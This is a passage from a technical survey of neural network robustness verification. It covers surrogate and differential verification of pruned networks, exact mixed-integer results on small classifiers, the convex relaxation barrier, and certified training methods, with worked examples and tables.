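For a two-layer example, suppose that pruning removes weights of norm 0.01 from the first layer and 0.02 from the second. The inputs are at most 1, the hidden values are at most 2, and the pruned second layer has norm 3. The change in the first layer causes a difference of 0.01 × 1, which the second layer can magnify to 0.03. The change in the second layer adds 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. Altogether

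τ = 3 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.07,

so the surrogate's lower bound must exceed 0.14 before it proves anything about f.

The values H belong to the original network, so computing them still requires propagating at least simple intervals through f. The formula also assumes that both networks have the same constants b in each layer. Developers often retrain a network after pruning it, which changes those constants, and each layer then needs an extra term for the largest such change. Rounding differences in a deployed model would need a separate allowance.

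### Ten inputs

The table applies the threshold of 0.14 to ten inputs, and then repeats the count with τ halved to 0.035.

| Input | L_g | U_g | Surrogate g | Original f, τ = 0.07 | Original f, τ = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | robust | robust | robust |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | robust | robust | robust |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | robust | robust | robust |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | robust | robust | robust |
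| 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | robust | undecided | robust |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 | robust | undecided | undecided |
| 7 | −0.10 | 0.20 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 8 | −0.20 | −0.05 | not robust | undecided | undecided |
| 9 | −0.50 | −0.20 | not robust | not robust | not robust |
| 10 | −1.20 | −0.90 | not robust | not robust | not robust |
| Bounds on R | | | 60% to 70% | 40% to 80% | 50% to 80% |

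The interval for g is ten percentage points wide, and the one for f is forty. Halving τ recovers only input 5. Recovering the full 60% to 70% interval would require τ below 0.025, because input 6 has a lower bound of only 0.05. If τ is above 0.45, the interval for f is 0% to 100%, which tells us nothing about R. How much the interval widens from g to f therefore depends on both τ and the number of inputs with margins near zero.

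### How loose the formula can be

In deep networks, the product of norms can make τ too large to be useful. If a network has ten layers and each pruned layer has norm 3, the formula multiplies a change in the first layer by 3⁹, or about 19,700. A change of norm 0.01 then adds almost 200 to τ, while the largest margin bound in the table above is 1.10. Wide layers can also make τ large, because the norm adds up the sizes of all the weights that pruning removes from a neuron. Removing 78 of a neuron's 784 incoming weights, each of size 0.01, gives ‖ΔW‖ = 0.78.

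The small network with margin 1 − |x| shows why the formula overestimates. Let f have one additional hidden neuron, so that the other class scores

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0.05 × ReLU(x − 0.5),

and let g be the copy without the last term. The true class scores 1 in both, and x lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The largest value of any hidden neuron is 0.8, so the formula gives τ = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. But the pruned neuron itself never exceeds 0.3, so the scores really differ by at most 0.015. The factor of 2 is also too cautious here, because pruning did not change the score of the true class.

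| Allowance subtracted from Φ_g = 0.2 | Lower bound on Φ_f |
|---|---|
| 2τ with the formula's τ, 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2τ with the smallest valid τ, 0.03 | 0.17 |
| largest difference between the two margins, 0.015 | 0.185 |

The last bound equals Φ_f, which f reaches at x = 0.8.

Some of this looseness is easy to remove. The dataset bounds use one τ for all inputs, so it must be large enough for the input that needs the largest. The proof also holds with a separate τ for each input, and this adds little computation because the values H already depend on the ball. Input 5 in the table, for example, only needs its own τ to be below 0.05. Bounding the difference between the two models' margins instead of their scores removes more of the looseness. If pruning lowered every score by 0.5, a τ based on scores would be 0.5 even though no margin had changed.

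Li and colleagues test how compactly they can encode a network, how quickly their bounds converge and how fast the search runs, but they do not compute τ for a pruned network or report the resulting interval for the original. The theorem is correct, but the paper gives no evidence that it yields a useful interval on a real network. The interval pruning used in their experiments is a different technique. It discards ReLU cases that cannot occur inside the ball, which does not change the network's function and so needs no allowance.

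### When a surrogate would save time

The upper bound in the theorem is often unnecessary. If U_g comes from an actual point in the ball, such as one found by attacking g, running f once at that point gives the exact margin of f there. For input 8, the surrogate has a margin of −0.05 at some point, so the margin of f there lies between −0.19 and 0.09. If the run shows that the margin of f is zero or less, the upper bound on R falls back to 70%. Attacking f directly also requires no 2τ allowance, and the attack can follow the gradient of f. The upper bound needs the allowance only when a verifier has computed U_g without producing a point.

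The lower bound is more valuable, because no attack can supply it. One could use the surrogate as the first stage of a cascade and send only the undecided inputs, numbers 5 to 8 in the example, to a verifier for f. Let T_g and T_f be the average verification times per input, and let the surrogate settle n of N inputs. By the formula for a cascade's total time, this is faster than verifying f on every input exactly when

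T_g / T_f < n / N.

If g settles six of ten inputs, verifying g would have to take less than 60% as long as verifying f to save time overall. In practice the requirement is probably stricter, because the inputs g settles have wide margins, and a verifier for f would tend to finish those quickly anyway.

In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) timed the incomplete verifier DeepZ on networks before and after pruning. With 90% of the weights pruned, the time per image fell from 81 to 49 seconds for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, but only from 32 to 27 seconds for an MNIST one. For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network it fell only from 148 to 146 seconds, partly because they pruned only the fully connected layers. By the inequality above, a surrogate would have to settle about 60%, 86% and 99% of the inputs on these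 three networks, respectively, to break even.

That looks unpromising, since a copy with a tenth of the weights is unlikely to have a small τ. But the timings are for a verifier that passes through the network once per region. A complete verifier's time can grow exponentially with the number of open ReLUs, so removing some of them could save much more time. If surrogates are worth using, it is probably with complete verifiers, but Li and colleagues do not report a comparison for these.

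### Bounding the difference directly

A separate line of work, differential verification, computes tight bounds on the difference between two networks. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced the method of pairing each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and analysing both networks together, layer by layer.

In the small example, pairing the networks tightens the bound on their difference. Interval analysis gives the other class's score a range of 0 to 1.615 in f and 0 to 1.6 in g. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −1.6 and 1.615, because the calculation ignores that both networks receive the same x. A lock-step analysis cancels the shared terms first, leaving only 0.05 × ReLU(x − 0.5), which lies between 0 and 0.015.

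An even simpler test compares two identical networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through such a case, in which the lock-step method returns a difference of exactly zero while separate analyses accumulate error. The formula of Li and colleagues also gives zero, since every ΔW is zero.

Later tools tightened the lock-step bounds. *NeuroDiff* (2020) added symbolic variables and was more than 1,000 times faster than an improved ReluDiff on many tasks. With an allowed output difference of 0.01, it completed 53 more of the 142 tasks than the improved ReluDiff.

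*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool based on zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share these variables, so zonotopes preserve dependencies between neurons that intervals lose. VeryDiff carries one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. At every layer, the difference is the previous layer's difference multiplied by one network's weights, plus the difference in weights multiplied by the other network's values.

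The formula for τ comes from the same recursion, but it replaces each part with its largest possible size, whereas VeryDiff keeps the signs and treats each neuron separately. VeryDiff also takes the ReLUs into account. If two paired neurons are both inactive throughout the ball, it sets their difference to zero, while the formula continues to magnify it. Of the nine combinations of active, inactive and open neurons, VeryDiff handles six without further approximation.

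The tool checks whether the outputs of two networks differ by less than a given amount everywhere in a region, which suits the surrogate theorem. For an input with lower bound L_g, the right amount is L_g/2. In the ten-input example, this would be 0.45 for input 1 but only 0.025 for input 6. This gives each input the most lenient test that still proves f robust.

On pruned MNIST networks, Teuber and colleagues proved 1,430% more such statements with the difference zonotope than without it. VeryDiff proved 352 of them, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 175. α,β-CROWN found more violations, 110 compared with 62, which Teuber and colleagues attribute to its attacks. They warn that larger differences in the weights and accumulating ReLU approximations may reduce the difference zonotope's advantage. This is the main difficulty for surrogates in general, because heavy pruning reduces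 the compute needed to verify g but also moves g further from f.

There are two further reasons to doubt that a tight τ can be obtained without much computation. First, deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a given difference is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as verifying a single network. Second, VeryDiff propagates zonotopes through both networks, which already gives a lower bound on the margin of f. If that bound is positive, no surrogate is needed. A difference bound helps when fast bounds on f fail but a more thorough search on g proves a wide margin.

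Teuber and colleagues found something similar when they checked whether two networks always predict the same class. Difference bounds slowed this task down. If the check includes inputs where the reference network g is almost tied between two classes, even a tiny difference can change the class f predicts, so a bound on the difference rules out very little. The bounds became useful when Teuber and colleagues required equal predictions only where g is confident, which guarantees it some margin. A confidence of at least δ implies a margin of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. By the 2τ theorem, the two networks then agree wherever g is at least 90% confident, provided that their scores differ by less than about 1.1.

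This kind of guarantee can cover regions much larger than a ball around one test image. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 such guarantees and α,β-CROWN proved 18. However, agreement with a reference does not imply robustness, because the copy also makes any mistakes that the reference makes with high confidence.

### Reusing the proof instead of the bound

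The methods so far transfer a number, L_g, which requires an allowance. Another method reuses part of the earlier proof to speed up verification of the new network. This needs no allowance, because the final proof is about the new network itself.

Ugare and colleagues do this with templates. A template is a box of values at an intermediate layer. The verifier has proved that the rest of the network gives the correct answer for every point in the box. Their tool, FANC, finds templates for the original network, enlarges them slightly in a few dimensions to suit the pruned copy, and checks once that they are still valid for the copy. For each region of allowed inputs, it then computes the range of values at the template's layer. If that range lies inside the box, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier continues to the output as usual.

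A patch of 2 × 2 pixels can be in 729 places in an MNIST image, and each place creates a separate region to verify. One template may work for most of these regions. FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than DeepZ on quantised networks, which store their weights at lower numerical precision, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. On pruned networks it was up to 2.8 times faster, with a median speedup of 1.48 times. Including the time to build the templates, the speedup over a series of pruned versions was between 1.36 and 1.73 times.

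The gain depends on how similar the networks are. Ugare and colleagues measure similarity with a constant c, which is the largest relative difference between the two networks' values at any layer, over a set of unperturbed images. The table gives their results for two fully connected networks.

| Weights pruned | c, MNIST | Speed-up, MNIST | c, CIFAR-10 | Speed-up, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
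| 10% | 0.003 | 2.72 | 0.0008 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 0.069 | 2.77 | 0.015 | 1.55 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 2.78 | 0.016 | 1.46 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.041 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.16 |

On MNIST, the benefit almost disappears between 60% and 70% pruning. The constant c cannot replace τ, because it covers the unperturbed images but not the balls around them. However, c does suggest how quickly a pruned copy diverges from its original.

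These savings probably don't extend to the ℓ∞ balls used for most certified accuracy figures. Ugare and colleagues tested patches, changes to a few pixels, rotation and brightening, most of which produce many regions per image. With a single ball per image, checking the template would take about as long as finishing the proof without it.

Even with many regions, templates can fail to save time. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that naive reuse can make verification slower. Their tool FastCert automatically selects the layers at which to place templates, and uses none if a speed-up is unlikely. It was 1.3 times faster on average than an existing template method. On one MNIST network with interval bounds, the speed-up over plain verification was only 1.02 times for the existing method and 1.40 times for FastCert.

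Complete verifiers can reuse the tree of splits from branch and bound. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts the search on the updated network from a modified version of the old network's final tree, instead of from the undivided ball. This is sound because the leaves together cover every combination of ReLU cases, whatever the weights are, and the verifier computes new bounds for each leaf. Starting from the leaves skips the n − 1 inner nodes of a binary tree with n leaves, which saves at most about half of the bound computations if the old splits suit the new network. Modifying the tree, for instance by removing splits that achieved little, can save more. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that such methods need two networks with the same architecture and similar weights. Pruning meets this condition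 if it sets weights to zero without removing neurons.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead saves conflicts, combinations of ReLU cases that the verifier has already ruled out. Reusing them in related queries on the same network speeds up verification by a factor of up to 1.9. A conflict stays valid when the ball shrinks, which helps when searching for an input's critical ε. It may no longer hold once the weights change, so a verifier would have to recheck it before using it on a pruned copy.

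## Exact verification of small networks: what lies in the gap

When a complete verifier settles every input in a test set, it gives R exactly, so researchers can measure both parts of the gap, R − C and E − R. Most exact results are for small classifiers, and even among these the sizes of the two parts vary widely with the verifier and the training method.

### The first exact figures for MNIST

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, published the first exact result for an MNIST classifier under the ℓ∞ norm at ε = 0.1. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the remaining 95.62% robust. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

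Their verifier, MIPVerify, writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative l to a positive u, the program describes its output y with an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

These conditions force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. A general-purpose solver then searches over the values of a by branch and bound.

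Only ReLUs whose input could still be either positive or negative need such a variable. MIPVerify computes intervals first and solves linear programs for tighter ranges only where the intervals leave the sign undetermined. The network with the 4.38% figure has 4,804 ReLUs, of which an average of 121 per image remained undetermined. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image, or about ten hours for the whole test set on eight processors. A network of the same architecture trained on PGD examples had an average of 546 undetermined ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image.

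Tjeng and colleagues determined, for every test image and each of five MNIST networks, whether an allowed perturbation could cause a misclassification. The table shows accuracies calculated from their error rates. C, the certified accuracy, comes from the best earlier incomplete verifier, and E, the accuracy under attack, comes from PGD.

| Network and ε | C | R | E | R − C | E − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
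| Convolutional, 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 6.82 | 1.14 |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 9.24 | 3.09 |
| Convolutional, 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 13.51 | 9.76 |
| Fully connected, 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% | 5.67 | 0.71 |

The verifier's looseness makes up more than half of the gap in every row, but the attack's share is substantial at large radii. At ε = 0.4, 22.85% of the images were correctly classified but breakable, and PGD missed 43% of these. At ε = 0.1, it missed 11% of such images. Each of the four convolutional networks had certified training for its own radius, so the trend down the table reflects the training as well as the radius.

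For each breakable image, Tjeng and colleagues computed the distance to the nearest counterexample. PGD with a single random start was very successful when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that many of its nearest counterexamples lie at a distance just under ε, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

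C can also rank networks in the wrong order. At ε = 0.3, a second convolutional network with ten times as many ReLUs as the one in the table has a true robust accuracy of about 75.8%, compared with 74.2% for the smaller network. But the earlier verifier had certified 58.0% of images for the larger network and 65.0% for the smaller, so choosing by C would have meant picking the less robust one. Accuracy under PGD ranked them correctly, at 80.3% for the larger and 77.3% for the smaller.

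### When a complete verifier runs out of time

The number of inputs left undecided at a time limit depends partly on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on their first network with three solvers, allowing 20 minutes per image. The commercial solver Gurobi decided every image. The open-source solvers left some undecided, so R was between 95.18% and 95.70% with Cbc and between 92.70% and 96.50% with GLPK. The GLPK interval extends further at both ends than the one from PGD and the earlier incomplete verifier.

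Even Gurobi left 16.45% of images undecided on an SDP-trained network with 500 hidden neurons, which placed R between 69.19% and 85.64%. An incomplete SDP verifier had already proved 372 of the undecided images robust. Combining the results input by input, as described earlier, raises the lower bound to 72.91%.

Tjeng and colleagues then pruned this network, setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero and rescaling the rest. The undecided share fell to 3.23% and the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while clean accuracy barely changed. By the earlier break-even rule, a surrogate with this speedup would need to settle only 22% of the inputs to save time, compared with 60% to 99% for the pruned networks that Ugare and colleagues timed with DeepZ. This is the best evidence so far that surrogates could be worthwhile with complete verifiers, but it is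 incomplete. Tjeng and colleagues did not bound the difference between the two networks, and a large τ could still make most of the proofs useless for the original.

### Binarized networks and rankings by attack

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, made exact verification fast by using networks in which each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and each hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1. A neuron's output then depends only on whether a count of its inputs reaches a threshold, so verification becomes a logic problem with counting rules. Jia and Rinard extended an existing logic solver to handle these rules directly, and trained the networks to have few non-zero weights and low thresholds. The solver then took at most about a hundredth of a second per image on average and settled every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image at the radii used for training.

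PGD has particular difficulty with these networks because they use a function that jumps from 0 to 1. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so the attack has to use the slope of a smooth curve instead. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, PGD accuracy was 80.70% for the smaller convolutional network, but exact accuracy was 66.42%. The attack missed more than half of the images that were correctly classified but breakable.

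Jia and Rinard used the exact results to check whether PGD ranks networks correctly. They trained two versions of each architecture, one with a small radius and one with a larger radius (0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10), and tested both at the small radius. Each arrow in the table points from the version trained with the smaller radius to the one trained with the larger.

| Network and test ε | PGD accuracy, E | Exact accuracy, R | E − R |
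|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller, 0.1 | 93.47% → 91.74% | 89.29% → 90.24% | 4.18 → 1.50 |
| MNIST, larger, 0.1 | 95.47% → 94.82% | 91.68% → 93.71% | 3.79 → 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller, 2/255 | 33.70% → 33.88% | 26.13% → 32.18% | 7.57 → 1.70 |
| CIFAR-10, larger, 2/255 | 38.22% → 32.45% | 30.49% → 31.20% | 7.73 → 1.25 |

Exact accuracy rose in all four cases, but PGD accuracy fell in three of them. In the fourth, the smaller CIFAR-10 network, exact accuracy rose by 6.05 points and PGD accuracy by only 0.18.

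To see how this can happen, write the difference between two models' PGD accuracies as

E₁ − E₂ = (R₁ − R₂) + [(E₁ − R₁) − (E₂ − R₂)].

The term in square brackets is the difference between the two models' shares of inputs that the attack missed. If this term has the opposite sign to the true difference in robustness and is larger in magnitude, the attack ranks the models in the wrong order. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, R rose by 0.71 points but the missed share fell by 6.48 points, so E fell by 5.77 points.

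Clean accuracy explains much of this. Training with the larger radius lowered that network's clean accuracy from 47.35% to 35.00%. Since E can never exceed clean accuracy, the second version could not have matched the first version's 38.22%, however robust it was. The first version correctly classified many more images that a perturbation could break, so PGD had more chances to miss one. A ranking based on a weak attack can therefore place a network higher because of clean accuracy that isn't robust.

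It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary networks. The borrowed slopes put PGD at a disadvantage, and an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, might have ranked the versions correctly. Jia and Rinard also trained each version only once, so the gain of 0.71 points could be chance. But the formula doesn't depend on the network being binarized, and PGD also missed a large share of breakable images on the ordinary network at ε = 0.4. An attack-based ranking of two models with similar E deserves little trust unless there is reason to think the attack works equally well on both.

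Jia and Rinard compare their larger MNIST network, which has an exact accuracy of 77.59% at ε = 0.3, to an ordinary network of the same architecture for which other researchers had certified 59.6%. The other researchers' verifier had timed out on 24.1% of the images, so the ordinary network's R could be as high as 83.7%, and either network could be more robust. The comparison is also complicated because the binarized MNIST networks round each pixel to a multiple of 0.61. Most of an MNIST image is black, and changing a completely black pixel by 0.3 does not affect the values the network receives.

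### One network, many verifiers

The experiments above measure R − C for one or two verifiers at a time. Li and colleagues compared a dozen on the same small ReLU network. The network classifies points from make_moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents in a plane, and gets all 100 test inputs right. The table shows how many inputs each verifier proved robust at each of five radii, out of the ten in the study.

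| Verifier | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 | ε = 0.30 | ε = 0.40 | ε = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSens | 89 | 37 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| ReluVal | 98 | 94 | 81 | 43 | 25 |
| AI2 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 46 | 25 |
| Sherlock | 98 | 95 | 90 | 59 | 29 |
| Neurify | 99 | 97 | 92 | 69 | 36 |
| Branch and bound (BaB) | 99 | 97 | 92 | 68 | 36 |
| Exact (mixed-integer program) | 99 | 97 | 92 | 69 | 36 |

At ε = 0.30, C ranges from 9% to 92% depending on the verifier, for a network whose true robust accuracy is 92%. A reader who saw only the MaxSens figure would think the network was fragile.

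The same verifier can also look nearly exact or very loose depending on the radius. AI2 misses at most three robust inputs up to ε = 0.30, then 23 at 0.40 and 11 at 0.50. Most inputs have margins wide enough at small radii for even a loose bound to verify them, while few robust inputs are left to miss at large radii.

BaB is complete in theory, but at ε = 0.40 it proved one fewer input robust than the exact program and two other complete verifiers did. A time limit or numerical tolerance could explain the difference. Neurify, which Li and colleagues list as incomplete, matched the exact count at all ten radii.

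These rankings do not carry over to other networks, even small ones. On a shallow ReLU network for Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, MaxSens came within one input of the exact count at all six radii tested. Li and colleagues' count of "vulnerable" inputs can include robust ones. At ε = 0.4 it is three for MaxSens and two for the exact program, so the third must be an input that has no counterexample but that MaxSens failed to prove robust.

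### How much a better relaxation can gain

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies the best that a large family of verifiers could achieve. This bears on whether a fast verifier could close most of R − C with better linear bounds.

The family includes CROWN and other methods that enclose each activation function separately. For a ReLU, the tightest such enclosure is a triangle. Its lower edges follow the ReLU, and its upper edge is the line that CROWN uses. Letting the variable a in the mixed-integer program take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. Salman and colleagues prove that an apparently different approach, which works with the dual of the original problem, has the same limit.

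A small example shows what the triangle loses. Let x lie between −1 and 1 and let the margin be

m(x) = 0.2 − ReLU(x) + ½ × ReLU(2x).

The two ReLU terms always cancel, so Φ is 0.2 and the input is robust. At x = 0, however, the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be as high as 0.5 while ReLU(2x) is 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.3. No x produces both values, but the relaxation allows them because each ReLU has its own triangle. Requiring a to be 0 or 1 removes the error, as does splitting at x = 0.

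Computing the best bound for a whole network requires solving linear programs for every neuron. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the result with a fast relaxation, PGD, and MIPVerify with a one-hour limit. The table shows four cases for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training and ε | C, fast relaxation | C, best relaxation | R, from MIPVerify | E, PGD |
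|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% to 79.57% | 79.63% |
| On PGD examples, 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% to 83.75% | 84.14% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 33.15% | 39.83% | 40.15% | 42.71% |

For the network trained on PGD examples, the best relaxation certified about 10 points more than the fast one, and MIPVerify proved another 27 points. At least 27 points of the gap were therefore due to the relaxation, and at least 0.39 were due to PGD. The remaining 18 could be due to either, because MIPVerify ran out of time.

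With certified training, however, the best relaxation at ε = 0.3 is within 0.32 points of the exact answer, while PGD is 2.56 points away, so most of the remaining gap comes from the attack. The barrier therefore depends on the network as well as the verifier, and a developer who can retrain the network may be able to avoid most of it.

One row of the original results, for a network with 500 hidden neurons, should not count as additional evidence because it probably describes a network that Tjeng and colleagues had already reported. Salman and colleagues label the network as trained with PGD, but its clean error, PGD result and both MIPVerify bounds are identical to those that Tjeng and colleagues published for their SDP-trained network.

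The barrier applies only to methods that treat each activation separately, given the range of its input. Branch and bound and SDP relaxations can both get past it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it without splitting or combining neurons, by considering the individual values that feed into a neuron. Its fast version produced better results than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

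### Why verifiers usually miss more than attacks

Distances help explain why R − C is often larger than E − R. On ten MNIST images per network, Salman and colleagues compared the largest radius that a relaxation could prove with the smallest at which PGD succeeded. For networks with ordinary or PGD training, the typical certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the PGD radius. Some of that difference could arise because PGD overestimates the true distance, but attacks can get much closer to it. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) found that, on small networks, the distances from a pool of strong attacks were on average only 4.09% longer than those from MIPVerify on MNIST and 2.21% longer on CIFAR-10.

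Suppose a verifier can prove every input robust up to at least 1/b of its critical ε, and an attack always finds a counterexample within q times the critical ε. Writing each accuracy as a function of the radius then gives

R(bε) ≤ C(ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ E(ε) ≤ R(ε/q).

With ε = 0.1, b = 2 and q = 1.04, the verifier can miss only robust inputs whose critical ε lies between 0.1 and 0.2, while the attack can miss only breakable ones between about 0.096 and 0.1. The first range is much wider, so it will usually contain more inputs. This is only a rough guide, because b and q vary from input to input and a single run of PGD does worse than a pool of attacks, but it fits the finding that PGD's misses cluster near ε. Even a small error in distance can produce a large E − R if many inputs have a critical ε just below the test radius.

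### How far the results generalise

The number of neurons is a poor guide to whether exact verification is possible. Tjeng and colleagues ran exact verification on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at ε = 8/255 and reached the time limit on only 0.31% of images. On average, only 1,906 ReLUs were not already fixed as active or inactive. The network had little practical use, however, because its clean accuracy was 27%. Eight years later, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* tested complete verifiers on CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,756 activations, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) still used MNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks.

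Recent methods narrow the gap on networks where earlier methods failed. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) combines a tighter relaxation with branch and bound for ℓ2 perturbations. Its certified accuracy is close to the PGD bound on most of its MNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks, so R is nearly determined there even though some inputs stay undecided. On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, it certified more than three times as many inputs as two leading branch-and-bound verifiers.

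Progress is less even when the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. On a network with 34,688 neurons, *FocusBranch* (2026) proved seven of nine candidate images robust to changes in three pixels, while a competing tool proved two. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, neither tool proved any of the five candidates. On one network, repeating the test with the same settings raised the number of images FocusBranch proved robust from 15 to 18 and lowered the competitor's from 18 to 12, which reversed their ranking.

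All of these measurements are subject to a selection effect. R is exact only where a complete verifier finishes, and it finishes most easily on networks with few open ReLUs, for which fast relaxations also tend to be tight. The values of R − C from fully settled networks are therefore probably too low for networks in general. The partly settled networks in Salman and colleagues' table are consistent with this, since even the best relaxation is loose by at least 17 and 27 points. The direction of any bias in E − R is unclear, because having few open ReLUs does not obviously make a network easier or harder to attack.

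The results in this section are also exact only for the network as a mathematical function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that rounding in deployed networks can invalidate such results, which a later section discusses.

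## Training benchmarks: certified and attacked accuracy on the same networks

Exact verification finishes most easily on networks with few open ReLUs. Certified training produces such networks by penalising computed worst-case bounds. Their certified accuracy is often close to their accuracy under attack, so R, which lies between them, is nearly known even for CIFAR-10. Certified training also lowers clean accuracy, which R cannot exceed.

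### What each loss rewards

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a loss. For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin m grows. Robust training should ideally minimise this loss at the worst point in the ball, where the margin is Φ. Finding Φ for every training image would take far too long, so training methods use a bound instead. The margin U found by an attack gives a loss that is too low, and a verifier's bound L gives one that is too high:

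log(1 + e^(−U)) ≤ log(1 + e^(−Φ)) ≤ log(1 + e^(−L)).

For the small network with margin 1 − |x| at radius 0.8, the exact worst-case loss is 0.60. An attack stuck at x = 0 gives 0.31, and plain interval bounds give 1.04.

**Adversarial training** minimises the left-hand side, usually with PGD. This trains the network to resist the attack but does nothing to bring L closer to Φ, so E can be high while C stays near zero.

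**IBP training** minimises the right-hand side, with L computed by interval bound propagation. Gowal and colleagues made it work by slowly increasing the radius over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting weight from the clean loss to the interval loss. Training can lower the interval loss by making the network more robust or by making its intervals tighter, and in practice it does both. R − C shrinks, but parameters that give tight intervals classify less accurately.

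**CROWN-IBP** uses intervals for the hidden layers and the CROWN relaxation for the output. In the small example this gives the exact loss of 0.60. Training with tighter bounds often doesn't produce better networks. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth loss, which is harder to minimise.

**SABR** computes interval bounds only over a small box around a point that PGD finds. If PGD reaches x = 0.8 in the example, a box one tenth as wide as the ball runs from 0.64 to 0.8. ReLU(−x) is zero throughout that box, so the interval bound on the margin is 0.2, which equals Φ. If PGD stays at x = 0, the box runs from −0.08 to 0.08 and the bound is 0.84, which is far too optimistic.

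**TAPS** splits the network in two, applies intervals to the first part and runs PGD on the second. Interval errors grow quickly with depth, and the attack's underestimate of the loss partly offsets them. In the small example, splitting after the ReLUs would gain nothing, because the intervals allow both ReLUs to reach 0.8 at the same time and the attack on the second part would find that impossible combination.

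**MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. In the example with the stuck attack, a weight of 0.4 on IBP gives an average of 0.60, and PGD's underestimate cancels IBP's overestimate. The weight sets the trade-off between tight intervals and clean accuracy.

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP no longer minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. C is still sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

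### Results under common conditions

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method, tuned the settings systematically and gave the verifier MN-BaB 1,000 seconds per image. Their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, include the adversarial methods PGD training and EDAC, a more recent variant that produces networks that resist attacks better at the larger radius.

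| Training | Clean, 2/255 | C, 2/255 | E, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | C, 8/255 | E, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | about 0 | 72.42 | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
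| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 35.69 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

"About 0" means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, as the next section discusses.

At 2/255, the IBP network has 11 undecided images out of 10,000 and the MTL-IBP network has 328. The MTL-IBP network is still much better, since its lower bound is eight points above the IBP network's upper bound. It would therefore be a mistake to choose a training method by the size of the gap between the bounds.

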